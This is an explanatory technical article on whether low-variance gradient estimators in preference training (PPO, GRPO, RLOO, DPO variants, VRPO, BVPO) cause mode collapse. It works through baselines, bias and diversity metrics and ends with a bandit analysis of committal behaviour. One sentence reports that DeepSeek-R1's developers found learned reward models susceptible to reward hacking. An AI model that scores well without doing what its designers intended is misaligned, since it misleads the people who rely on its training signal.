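# Does low-variance preference optimization cause mode collapse and loss of diversity?

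## Background: preference training, noisy gradients and output diversity

Preference optimization is a training stage in which developers adjust a language model to produce responses that people, or a program standing in for them, rate highly. It helped turn text predictors into chat assistants, but it also usually narrows the range of answers a model gives when asked the same question many times. In the severe case, which researchers call mode collapse, the model puts nearly all the probability on a few kinds of response, although others would be as good or as legitimate. This differs from a failed training run because a collapsed model may score very well.

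Preference-training algorithms estimate each update to the model from random samples, so the direction of the update varies from batch to batch. Engineers have worked hard to reduce this variation. Whether reducing it contributes to the loss of output diversity is disputed, and understanding the dispute requires knowing how the training works.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. It can therefore be treated as a policy $\pi(y|x)$, which gives the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large base model that is given the start of a sentence about the American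 president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and an internet gambling law.

The recipe that became standard is the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used at OpenAI to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these on some 13,000 prompts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 preference pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. From these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that gives any response a single score $r(x,y)$, by minimizing

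$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under this loss, a score gap of zero means a labeler is equally likely to prefer either response, and a gap of one means the labeler has about a 73 percent chance of preferring the higher-scoring response. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

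The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The reward model gives each response a single score, so when labelers split over a pair, the minority's view is reflected only in the small gap between the two scores.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train a policy directly on preference pairs with a classification loss. This method, known as DPO, needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no responses during training.

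When a program can check the answer, a learned reward model is unnecessary too. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, named this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A response to a mathematics problem receives a fixed reward (10 in *Tulu 3*) if its final answer is correct and zero otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also trained its reasoning model on rule-based rewards, because its developers had found learned reward models susceptible to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

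Much of the recent evidence on diversity comes from RLVR, where correctness is easy to check. This evidence is relevant to preference training because the update rules are largely the same. It applies only partly, though, because questions on which people's values differ don't have a single right answer, as mathematics problems usually do. Current models also go through several of these training stages in turn, often in many rounds, which makes it hard to attribute a loss of diversity to any one stage.

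### The objective

Most of these methods aim, openly or implicitly, at the same target:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

In words: for prompts drawn from a dataset $D$, make the average reward of the policy's responses as high as possible, minus a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference model is usually the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

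$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

and $\beta$ sets its weight. A response that the policy now writes ten times as often as the reference model did adds $\log 10$, about 2.3, each time it comes up.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it maintains diversity by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. How well it maintains diversity depends on the shape of the policy that maximizes this objective, which is disputed. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the move to RLVR, and that many codebases for reasoning models turn them off entirely.

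### Why the gradient is noisy

To climb towards the objective, an algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ raises the average reward fastest. The basic recipe, REINFORCE, rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the average reward. (To include the penalty, one can subtract $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the reward.) The last factor is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. The bracket in front of it is the advantage: how much better the response scored than a baseline $b(x)$. A response above the baseline becomes more likely and one below it less likely. The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled response. The reason is that probabilities sum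 to one, so the directions $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, averaged over the policy's own responses, cancel out.

No one can compute that average exactly because there are too many possible responses, so algorithms sample a few and average over those. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses per prompt in their main experiments. A different five would have given a different gradient. Lambert adds that the problem gets worse when rewards are sparse, as with right-or-wrong checking, because the scores are then only zeros and ones. The simpler algorithms also apply one score to every token of a response, so a good step in a failed solution is penalized as much as the error that made it fail.

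Suppose a policy has only two responses, A and B, equally likely, with rewards 1 and 0, and its one parameter is the log-odds of A. The true gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, drawing A gives an estimate of 0.5 and drawing B gives 0, so the estimate is correct on average but every individual draw is off by 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward makes either draw give exactly 0.25. Practical methods for reducing gradient variance seldom remove all of it, and some also introduce bias, meaning that the average estimate no longer equals the true gradient.

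### Three things called variance

Discussions of this subject use "variance" for three quantities. Gradient variance is how much the estimated gradient changes from one random sample to another. Reward variance is the spread of scores among responses to a prompt. Output diversity is the variety of the responses.

In the toy case, the baseline removed all the gradient variance without changing the reward variance or the output diversity. The rewards were still 1 and 0, and the policy still produced A and B half the time each. Reward variance and output diversity also need not rise and fall together. Ten very different poems may all earn the same score, while ten nearly identical solutions to an equation may earn different rewards because half contain an arithmetic error. If reducing gradient variance does reduce output diversity, it must do so over many updates, as each update changes how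 likely each response is to appear in the next sample.

A correlation between low gradient variance and low output diversity would be weak evidence that the first causes the second. When an ordinary softmax policy nearly always writes the same response, its samples barely differ and its REINFORCE gradient shrinks towards zero. Collapse can therefore lower gradient variance, whatever caused the collapse. Experiments that change the gradient estimator and then measure output diversity are more informative.

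Exploration is the variety of responses a policy tries during training, while diversity, without qualification, is the variety it produces once training is over. A policy may explore widely and then settle on one answer, which is often what a user with a mathematics problem wants. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) separates online methods, which train on responses the policy itself generates, from offline methods such as DPO, which use a fixed dataset. Exploration plays a role only in online training, where a good response that the policy never samples is never rewarded. In offline training, the dataset determines in advance what the policy can learn from, but diversity can still be measured afterwards.

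### Measures of diversity and calibration

**Entropy** measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

$$H=-\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\pi(y|x).$$

Entropy is 0.69 nats for two equally likely responses, 0.06 for a 99-to-1 split, and zero for a policy with only one response. Researchers usually track next-token entropy, which is easy to record during training but doesn't distinguish different wordings of the same idea from different ideas.

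**Embedding distance** avoids this problem by comparing meanings. A separate network turns each response into a vector, called an embedding, and the measure is the average cosine distance over all pairs of responses. Identical responses score 0. The results can differ greatly from those of word counts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared a base model with a descendant trained to reason step by step, using a set of creative-writing prompts. The trained model's responses were more varied in wording, with one measure rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but more similar in meaning, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

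The **Vendi score** converts such similarities into a count. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, take the $n\times n$ matrix $K$ of similarities between $n$ samples, compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and define the score as

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

the effective number of dissimilar items. A sample of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares, with no similarity between the two kinds, scores about 1.4, because the squares are rare. An even split would score 2.

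The Vendi score reflects increases in diversity more clearly than the average distance does. As the number of equally common and wholly dissimilar kinds of response goes from two to four to eight, the Vendi score doubles each time. The average distance goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 (counting each item's zero distance from itself), and changes little as more kinds are added. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested how 21 embedding-based measures respond to the number of categories in a dataset, how evenly items are spread across them, and how far apart the categories are. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Their datasets had 10,000 items each, but studies of language models often draw only a dozen or two responses per prompt, so the ranking may not apply to them.

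**pass@k** is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. The usual estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), uses $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 samples pass, so pass@1 is 0.25 and the formula gives a pass@10 of about 0.95. Pass@k is indirect evidence of diversity. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves the same half of the problems both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but pass@16 is close to 1 for the first model and still 0.5 for the second. Pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers.

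**Expected calibration error** measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and 70 are right, the error is 0.20. Calibration is distinct from diversity, but the two are connected when researchers use how often a model repeats an answer as its confidence. A loss of diversity then raises measured confidence whether or not accuracy rises.

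All measures that rely on samples also depend on the sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. They used the same temperature for every model to make the comparison fair.

### The question and the rival answers

Suppose two training runs share a starting model, data, reward, penalty and number of updates, and differ only in the variance of their gradient estimators. Does the lower-variance run try fewer kinds of response during training, and does its final policy spread its probability over fewer kinds of equally good response? This comparison is hard to arrange because changing the estimator often changes more than the variance.

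A policy may lose diversity because the gradient estimator makes it commit too early. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, found that two baselines with identical gradient variance could lead to very different behaviour. The lower baseline quickly pushed the policy towards whatever it had sampled, which suggests that variance alone does not explain the difference. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise attributes the benefit of a common baseline to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance.

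A nearly opposite answer is that lower variance preserves diversity, because noise alone can make a policy favour one of several equally good responses.

A third explanation is that the damage comes from bias in the gradient. Shah and colleagues show that a popular low-variance estimate of the KL penalty produces a gradient that is wrong on average.

Others attribute the loss of diversity to the objective. If its optimum is a concentrated policy, even a perfect optimizer with no noise would reach that policy. Still others attribute the loss to fixed preference pairs, which provide information only about the responses they contain.

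The remaining possible cause is the training data more broadly. Karouzos and colleagues tracked two families of models trained with the same sequence of methods on different data, and the families lost diversity at different stages.

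## How training methods reduce gradient variance, and which add bias

Gradient noise has several sources. Training uses only a small number of responses per prompt, some prompts are much easier than others, and a reasoning model can reach the same answer by many routes. In one kind of language model, even the probability of a given response is an estimate. Engineers have methods for reducing the noise from each source. Some of these methods add no bias, but the rest shift the average gradient away from the intended one, and using more samples does not correct the shift.

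### Subtracting a baseline

Take a single prompt, and write $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. If the baseline $b$ does not depend on $y$, its contribution to the average gradient is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_y[b\,s]&=b\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y|x)}\\&=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.\end{aligned}$$

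So $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)s]=\mathbb{E}[r\,s]$ for any such $b$. The variance, on the other hand, does depend on $b$. With one parameter, so that $s$ is a single number, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2s^2\big]-\big(\mathbb{E}[r\,s]\big)^2.$$

Only the first term contains $b$. Its derivative is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(r-b)s^2]$, which is zero at

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r\,s^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

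Chung and colleagues give the same derivation for many parameters, where $s^2$ becomes the squared length of the gradient vector. The variance-minimizing baseline is therefore an average reward that gives extra weight to responses that would move the parameters a long way if drawn. These are typically responses with low probability under the policy.

Suppose again that a policy chooses between two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and that its one parameter is the log-odds of the good one. If it now picks the good response with probability 0.8, $s$ is 0.2 for the good response and −0.8 for the bad one.

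| Baseline | Estimate if the good response comes up (80%) | Estimate if the bad one comes up (20%) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.0064 |
| 0.8 (the mean reward) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.0576 |
| 0.2 ($b^*$) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

Most methods try to approximate the mean reward as their baseline, but in this example it gives nine times the variance of using no baseline. The increase comes from the rare bad response, whose large $s$ multiplies a large negative advantage. If $p$ is the probability of the good response, the variance in this example is $p(1-p)\,(b-(1-p))^2$, so the best baseline is $b = 1-p$. The mean reward, $p$, gives lower variance than no baseline only when $p$ is below two thirds. Subtracting the mean reward therefore does not guarantee a low-variance gradient, particularly on prompts that the policy already answers well.

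Chung and colleagues express the gap between the two baselines as a covariance:

$$b^*=\mathbb{E}[r]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,s^2)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

As training makes the high-reward responses likely, their $s^2$ shrinks, the covariance usually turns negative, and the mean reward ends up above $b^*$. Because the variance is quadratic in $b$, baselines equally far above and below $b^*$ give the same variance. In the example, baselines of −0.4 and 0.8 both give a variance of 0.0576. Chung and colleagues used such pairs to hold the variance fixed while they studied how readily a policy concentrates on what it has already sampled.

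Computing $b^*$ exactly for a language model takes a separate gradient calculation for every response, which is too expensive. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, replaced the gradient's squared length with a quantity that the model's output probabilities already supply. For a sampled token $y_t$ it is

$$1-2\pi(y_t)+\sum_v\pi(v)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. In the two-response example this gives 0.08 for the good response and 1.28 for the bad one, the same ratio of 1 to 16 as the true $s^2$, and so the same $b^*$ of 0.2. Their method adds these quantities up from the start of a response and computes a different baseline at each token position. With four responses per prompt it matched the performance of training with 32, and it cut the number of generated tokens by more than 65 percent.

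Li and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call training collapse, which is different from mode collapse. In training collapse, the gradient suddenly surges after hundreds of steps and the model's scores crash, so the run fails.

### RLOO and GRPO: baselines from the other responses

In practice nobody knows a prompt's mean reward either, so algorithms estimate it. The simplest estimate is a moving average of all rewards so far in training, which ignores the difference between easy and hard prompts. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and gives each one the average reward of the others as its baseline:

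$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

The policy draws its responses independently, so this baseline does not depend on response $i$ and the two-line proof applies. Lambert points out that the estimator stays exactly unbiased because the baseline leaves out the response's own reward. The method also needs no second network to predict rewards, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists the memory savings as one of its advantages.

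Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning and later used to train R1, subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning models, gives the formula as

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}.$$

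The group mean includes the response's own reward, so the proof no longer holds. The resulting bias is harmless, however. A little algebra shows that

$$r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)=\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}.$$

If four responses earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, RLOO assigns advantages of 1/3 to each success and −1 to the failure, while subtracting the group mean gives 1/4 and −3/4. The second gradient points the same way and is three quarters as long, so a slightly larger learning rate compensates. Li and colleagues likewise describe the bias from subtracting the group mean as negligible and of order $1/N$ for a group of $N$. This reasoning does not extend to dividing by the standard deviation.

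Taking more samples per prompt reduces noise in a second way, by averaging the update over a larger group. With a fixed baseline, the variance of the update falls in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of responses per prompt, so halving the typical error takes four times as many responses. This adds no bias, but it complicates experiments on diversity because a larger group also gives the policy more chances to find an unusual good response. A run with 32 responses per prompt therefore explores more than a run with four, even before the lower variance has any effect.

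### Learned value functions in PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network, the value function or critic, to predict the reward still to come from a partly written response. Write $h_t$ for the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$, $V(h_t)$ for the prediction and $r_t$ for the reward at that token. In preference training $r_t$ is usually zero, apart from the KL penalty, until the last token. PPO's advantage estimate is

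$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t),$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ the predictions in the middle cancel, leaving the reward the response actually went on to earn minus $V(h_t)$. The critic is then an ordinary baseline, and an inaccurate critic costs variance but adds no bias. At $\lambda=0$ only one step remains, and the estimate uses the critic's prediction for everything after the current token. That removes the noise of how the rest of the response happened to turn out, but any error in the critic now goes directly into the average gradient.

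In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether accepting some bias to reduce variance is worthwhile in preference training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data with $\lambda$ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Reward fell each time they lowered $\lambda$, so the noisiest and least biased setting, $\lambda = 1$, did best. In their main comparison, which used GPT-4 as the judge, RLOO with four samples had a higher win rate than PPO on all three combinations of model and dataset, by 10, 15 and 32 percentage points.

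Their explanation is that a pretrained and fine-tuned model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients are much less noisy than those of a policy that starts from random parameters. If so, the usual argument for accepting bias to reduce variance comes from a setting unlike preference training. The explanation also makes a narrow starting policy one reason the variance is low, which reverses the usual worry that low-variance optimization reduces diversity.

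Ahmadian and colleagues also measured diversity, as the variety of word sequences in the trained models' responses. The score for word pairs was 0.50 for REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline and 0.43 for RLOO with four samples, the lower-variance method. Response length may explain this difference, because longer texts repeat more word pairs and RLOO's responses were 61 tokens long, against 47 for REINFORCE. Across the eight methods compared, from PPO (17 tokens, 0.60) to DPO (104 tokens, 0.39), the score never rose as length increased. The scores are also weak evidence of how many different answers each policy could give, because the default evaluation setting was greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so produces only one answer per prompt.

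### VRPO: reducing noise in diffusion language models

DPO needs the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model. An ordinary language model gives this exactly, as the sum of its token log-probabilities. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in masked tokens and writes a response by starting from fully masked text and revealing tokens in stages, so it has no fixed left-to-right sequence of probabilities to add up. Developers can instead estimate a lower bound on the log-probability, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The ELBO measures how well the model restores masked tokens, averaged over random amounts of masking and random choices of which tokens to mask.

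Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, put this bound, $\mathcal{B}$, in place of the log-probabilities. The quantity inside the DPO loss, which they call the preference score, then becomes

$$\beta\big[\mathcal{B}_{\theta}(y_w)-\mathcal{B}_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big]-\beta\big[\mathcal{B}_{\theta}(y_l)-\mathcal{B}_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big].$$

All four terms are noisy. Their method, Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO), reduces the noise in three ways.

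It first draws more masked copies of each response, eight by default, for roughly eight times the computation. Next, it spreads them as widely as possible. With $n_t$ masking levels and $m$ masked copies at each level, the variance of one estimate is

$$\frac{V_{\text{level}}}{n_t}+\frac{V_{\text{mask}}}{n_t\,m},$$

where $V_{\text{level}}$ is the variance between levels and $V_{\text{mask}}$ the variance within them. For a fixed total $n_t m$ the second term is constant, so the best allocation is one copy at each of as many levels as the budget allows. The third device, which they call antithetic sampling, uses the same masks for the policy and the reference model. If a particular mask is unusually hard to fill in, it lowers both estimates, and much of the error disappears in the subtraction.

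None of this biases the preference score. But the loss applies a curved function, $-\log\sigma$, to that score, so noise in the score changes the average loss. Suppose the true score is 0, where the loss is 0.69, but the estimate is +2 or −2 with equal probability. The average loss is then 1.13. Zhu and colleagues prove that this bias is no larger than the typical standard deviation of the score estimate. Reducing the variance therefore also lowers the limit on the bias, so the usual trade-off between the two does not arise.

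They also varied each technique separately. Going from one masked copy to eight cut the variance of the score from 44 to 1.0 and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 80.1 to 83.3 percent. With four copies, removing the shared masks raised that variance from 2.2 to about 2,184, but GSM8K accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 percent, and the score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, rose from 13.9 to 15.6. The effect was probably mild because the reference model's noise has no gradient of its own and affects an update only through the weight the loss puts on each pair. The measured gradient variance rose only about fourfold, from 2.5 to 10.6.

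As another reason, Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied patterns in the data. They did not test this hypothesis, and it concerns variety in what the model is trained on, not in what it writes. Their evaluation covers mathematics, science, code, general knowledge and instruction following, but does not measure output diversity. VRPO would in any case be a poor test of whether lower-variance gradients make a policy's outputs less diverse, because it trains offline on fixed preference pairs.

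### Dividing, clipping and the KL estimate

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes updates more uniform in size across prompts. *Part I* credits this with keeping the training signal reliable when rewards are sparse. Division also changes how much each prompt counts. With right-or-wrong rewards and 16 responses, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 if the policy gets eight right, so division doubles the advantages. If it gets 15 right, the standard deviation is 0.24 and division multiplies the advantages by about four. In a large group, division changes the gradient from that of the success rate $p$ to that of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which rises steeply near 0 and 1. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *OR Else* (2026), a proposal for replacing PPO's clipped loss, notes that implementations add a small constant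 to avoid dividing by zero then.

Clipping addresses noise from stale data. PPO and GRPO often make several updates on one batch, and by the later updates the policy has moved away from the version that wrote the responses. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each token by the ratio $\rho_t$ of its present probability to its probability when sampled. A few very large ratios could then dominate the batch, so PPO maximizes

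$$\min\Big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, clipping removes a token with a positive advantage from the gradient once it is more than 20 percent likelier than when the policy sampled it, and a token with a negative advantage once it is more than 20 percent less likely. Because these terms are not dropped at random, the average gradient is biased. How much this matters depends on how far the policy moves between batches. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average, and turning it off either slightly improved performance or made no difference. *OR Else* treats the advantage estimate and the clipped loss as separate design choices, and an experimenter can change one without the other.

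The KL penalty is also an average over responses, and so it too needs an estimate. The direct one is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each sampled response, which is right on average but often negative, although the true divergence never is. A popular alternative with lower variance is

$$u-1-\log u,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}.$$

For the policy that picks the good response with probability 0.8, and a reference model that picks each response half the time, both estimates average 0.193, the true divergence, but the low-variance estimate has a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.31. GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and the software then differentiates the estimate with the sampled responses held fixed. This ignores how changing the policy also changes which responses come up. In this example the true gradient of the divergence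 is 0.22, but the low-variance estimate gives 0.30 on average. Shah and colleagues identified this error, in which an estimator is unbiased for the size of a penalty but biased for its gradient.

### BVPO: mixing in a gradient without the reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long trace, $z$, before its final answer, $y$. People's preferences usually concern the answer, so DPO should use the answer's total probability over all the traces that could lead to it, $\sum_z\pi(z,y|x)$. There are too many traces to add up, so developers normally use the one trace the model sampled, and the gradient varies with that trace.

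Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, proposed Bias–Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO), which mixes this gradient, $g_t$, with a second one, $g_e$, from responses that the model writes with its reasoning turned off:

$$g_c=\alpha\,g_t+(1-\alpha)\,g_e.$$

Since $g_e involves no trace, mixing it in multiplies the variance due to trace sampling by $\alpha^2$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the value the researchers use in all their experiments, this variance falls by three quarters. Mixing may increase bias, because a model's answers without reasoning differ from its answers after reasoning. They derive the $\alpha$ that minimizes squared bias plus variance and prove that the resulting mixture is at least as accurate as the better of the two gradients. But the formula requires the bias of each gradient relative to the true one, which nobody can compute,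 and the guarantee does not cover a fixed value of 0.5.

BVPO was used to train three reasoning models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it won 26.1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, against 18.3 percent for DPO. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 62.3 percent, against 61.0 for DPO. Lower variance may not be the only reason for these gains, because BVPO also trains on a second set of preference pairs, without reasoning, and that data may help by itself. The noise BVPO targets also differed widely between models. Turning reasoning on multiplied the variance of a response's log-probability by 10 in the 7-billion-parameter model but by only 1.2 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

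The paper has no measure of output diversity. For the smaller mathematics benchmarks, the researchers drew 32 answers to each problem, enough to calculate pass@32, but they reported only average accuracy. BVPO and VRPO were both designed to reduce variance in preference optimization, but their published results don't show whether either one makes a model's outputs less diverse.

### The devices compared

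The last column judges each device against the objective that its method sets out to optimize.

| Device | Noise it is meant to cut | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that does not depend on the response | Variation in the size of the reward | Yes, though a poor choice can raise the variance |
| Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | The same, with an estimate for each prompt | Yes |
| Group mean (GRPO, before division) | The same | Only up to a factor of $1-1/k$; the direction is right |
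| Learned value function (PPO), $\lambda=1$ | Differences between prompts and between partial responses | Yes |
| Learned value function (PPO), $\lambda<1$ | Also how the rest of a response turns out | No, unless the critic is exact |
| More samples per prompt | The chance choice of responses | Yes |
| More masked copies, optimal allocation and shared masks (VRPO) | Random masking | Yes for the preference score; the loss keeps a bias, with a bound that tightens as the variance falls |
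| Division by the group's standard deviation (GRPO) | Uneven update sizes between prompts | No |
| Clipping of probability ratios (PPO, GRPO) | Extreme weights on stale samples | No, whenever a clip takes effect |
| Low-variance KL estimate in the loss (GRPO) | Scatter in the estimated penalty | Yes for the penalty's value, no for its gradient |
| Mixing in a gradient without reasoning (BVPO) | The chance choice of reasoning trace | Generally no |

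## The view that variance reduction can make a policy commit too early

A baseline that ignores the sampled response adds no bias, so bias cannot explain any loss of diversity it causes. Chung and colleagues argue that such a baseline can still do harm. A policy trained online learns from its own responses, and a baseline that is too low makes it repeat whatever it happened to generate first. Their strongest result is a case where the baseline that minimizes gradient variance is low enough to cause this, while a higher-variance baseline always leads the policy to the best response.

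### How a low baseline reinforces early samples

Their theory concerns bandits, which are problems with a single decision among a few options, called arms. An arm corresponds to a complete response to one prompt. The policy has one parameter $\theta_a$ per arm and picks arm $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$. The main results use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to allow for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. After drawing arm $a$, it changes only that arm's parameter:

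$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a+\alpha\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Dividing by $\pi(a)$ makes up for how seldom a rare arm comes up, but it also means that one draw of a rare arm can move the policy a long way.

If the reward is above the baseline, the drawn arm becomes more likely, even when other arms are better. That arm is then more likely to be drawn again, which would raise its probability further. With positive rewards and a baseline of zero, every draw makes the drawn arm more likely. The average update still favours the best arm, because better arms get bigger increases. But that average is over many draws from one fixed policy, and the policy changes after each draw.

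Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. When the baseline is above the reward, drawing an arm instead makes it less likely and all the others more likely, so the policy tends to draw a different arm next. They call this non-committal behaviour.

Chung and colleagues prove that breaking the loop between sampling and updating helps. If the arms are drawn from a separate distribution that keeps every arm reasonably likely, and the update corrects for the difference between that distribution and the policy, the policy converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline. A mixture of the policy and a uniform choice is enough. This remedy is hard to apply to language models, because a uniform choice among all possible strings of tokens would produce almost only gibberish.

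### Equal variance, opposite behaviour

Chung and colleagues used a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 to separate this effect from variance. The parameters start at (0, 3, 5), which gives the best arm a probability of 0.6 percent and the worst 88 percent, and the step size is 0.025. They compared the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$ with $b^*+\tfrac12$ and $b^*-\tfrac12$, which have the same variance as each other.

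For the natural gradient, $b^*$ is the average of the rewards weighted by $1/\pi(a)$, which is 0.98 at the start. The table shows how much the first update would change each arm's parameter if the policy drew that arm.

| Arm drawn | Starting probability | $b^*-\tfrac12$ (0.48) | $b^*$ (0.98) | $b^*+\tfrac12$ (1.48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0.6% | +2.21 | +0.09 | −2.03 |
| Reward 0.7 | 11.9% | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.16 |
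| Reward 0 | 87.6% | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All three baselines move the policy in the same direction on average. Only the lowest baseline raises the 0.7 arm's probability when the policy draws that arm. With the highest baseline, drawing any arm lowers that arm's probability, but the best arm still becomes more likely on average because the policy draws the other two far more often.

Chung and colleagues ran 15 trials per baseline. With $b^*-\tfrac12$, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and in some trials it settled on the 0.7 arm. Some trials with $b^*$ also ended at that arm. With $b^*+\tfrac12$, every trial ended at the best arm, though convergence could be slower. With the policy's mean reward as the baseline, every trial also reached the best arm, but slowly. They repeated the experiment with 40 trials per baseline and found the same pattern.

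### Why the minimum-variance baseline can fail

Theorem 1 of the paper proves this observation with a three-armed bandit. There, the natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of converging to a suboptimal arm, while another baseline with higher variance reaches the best arm with probability 1.

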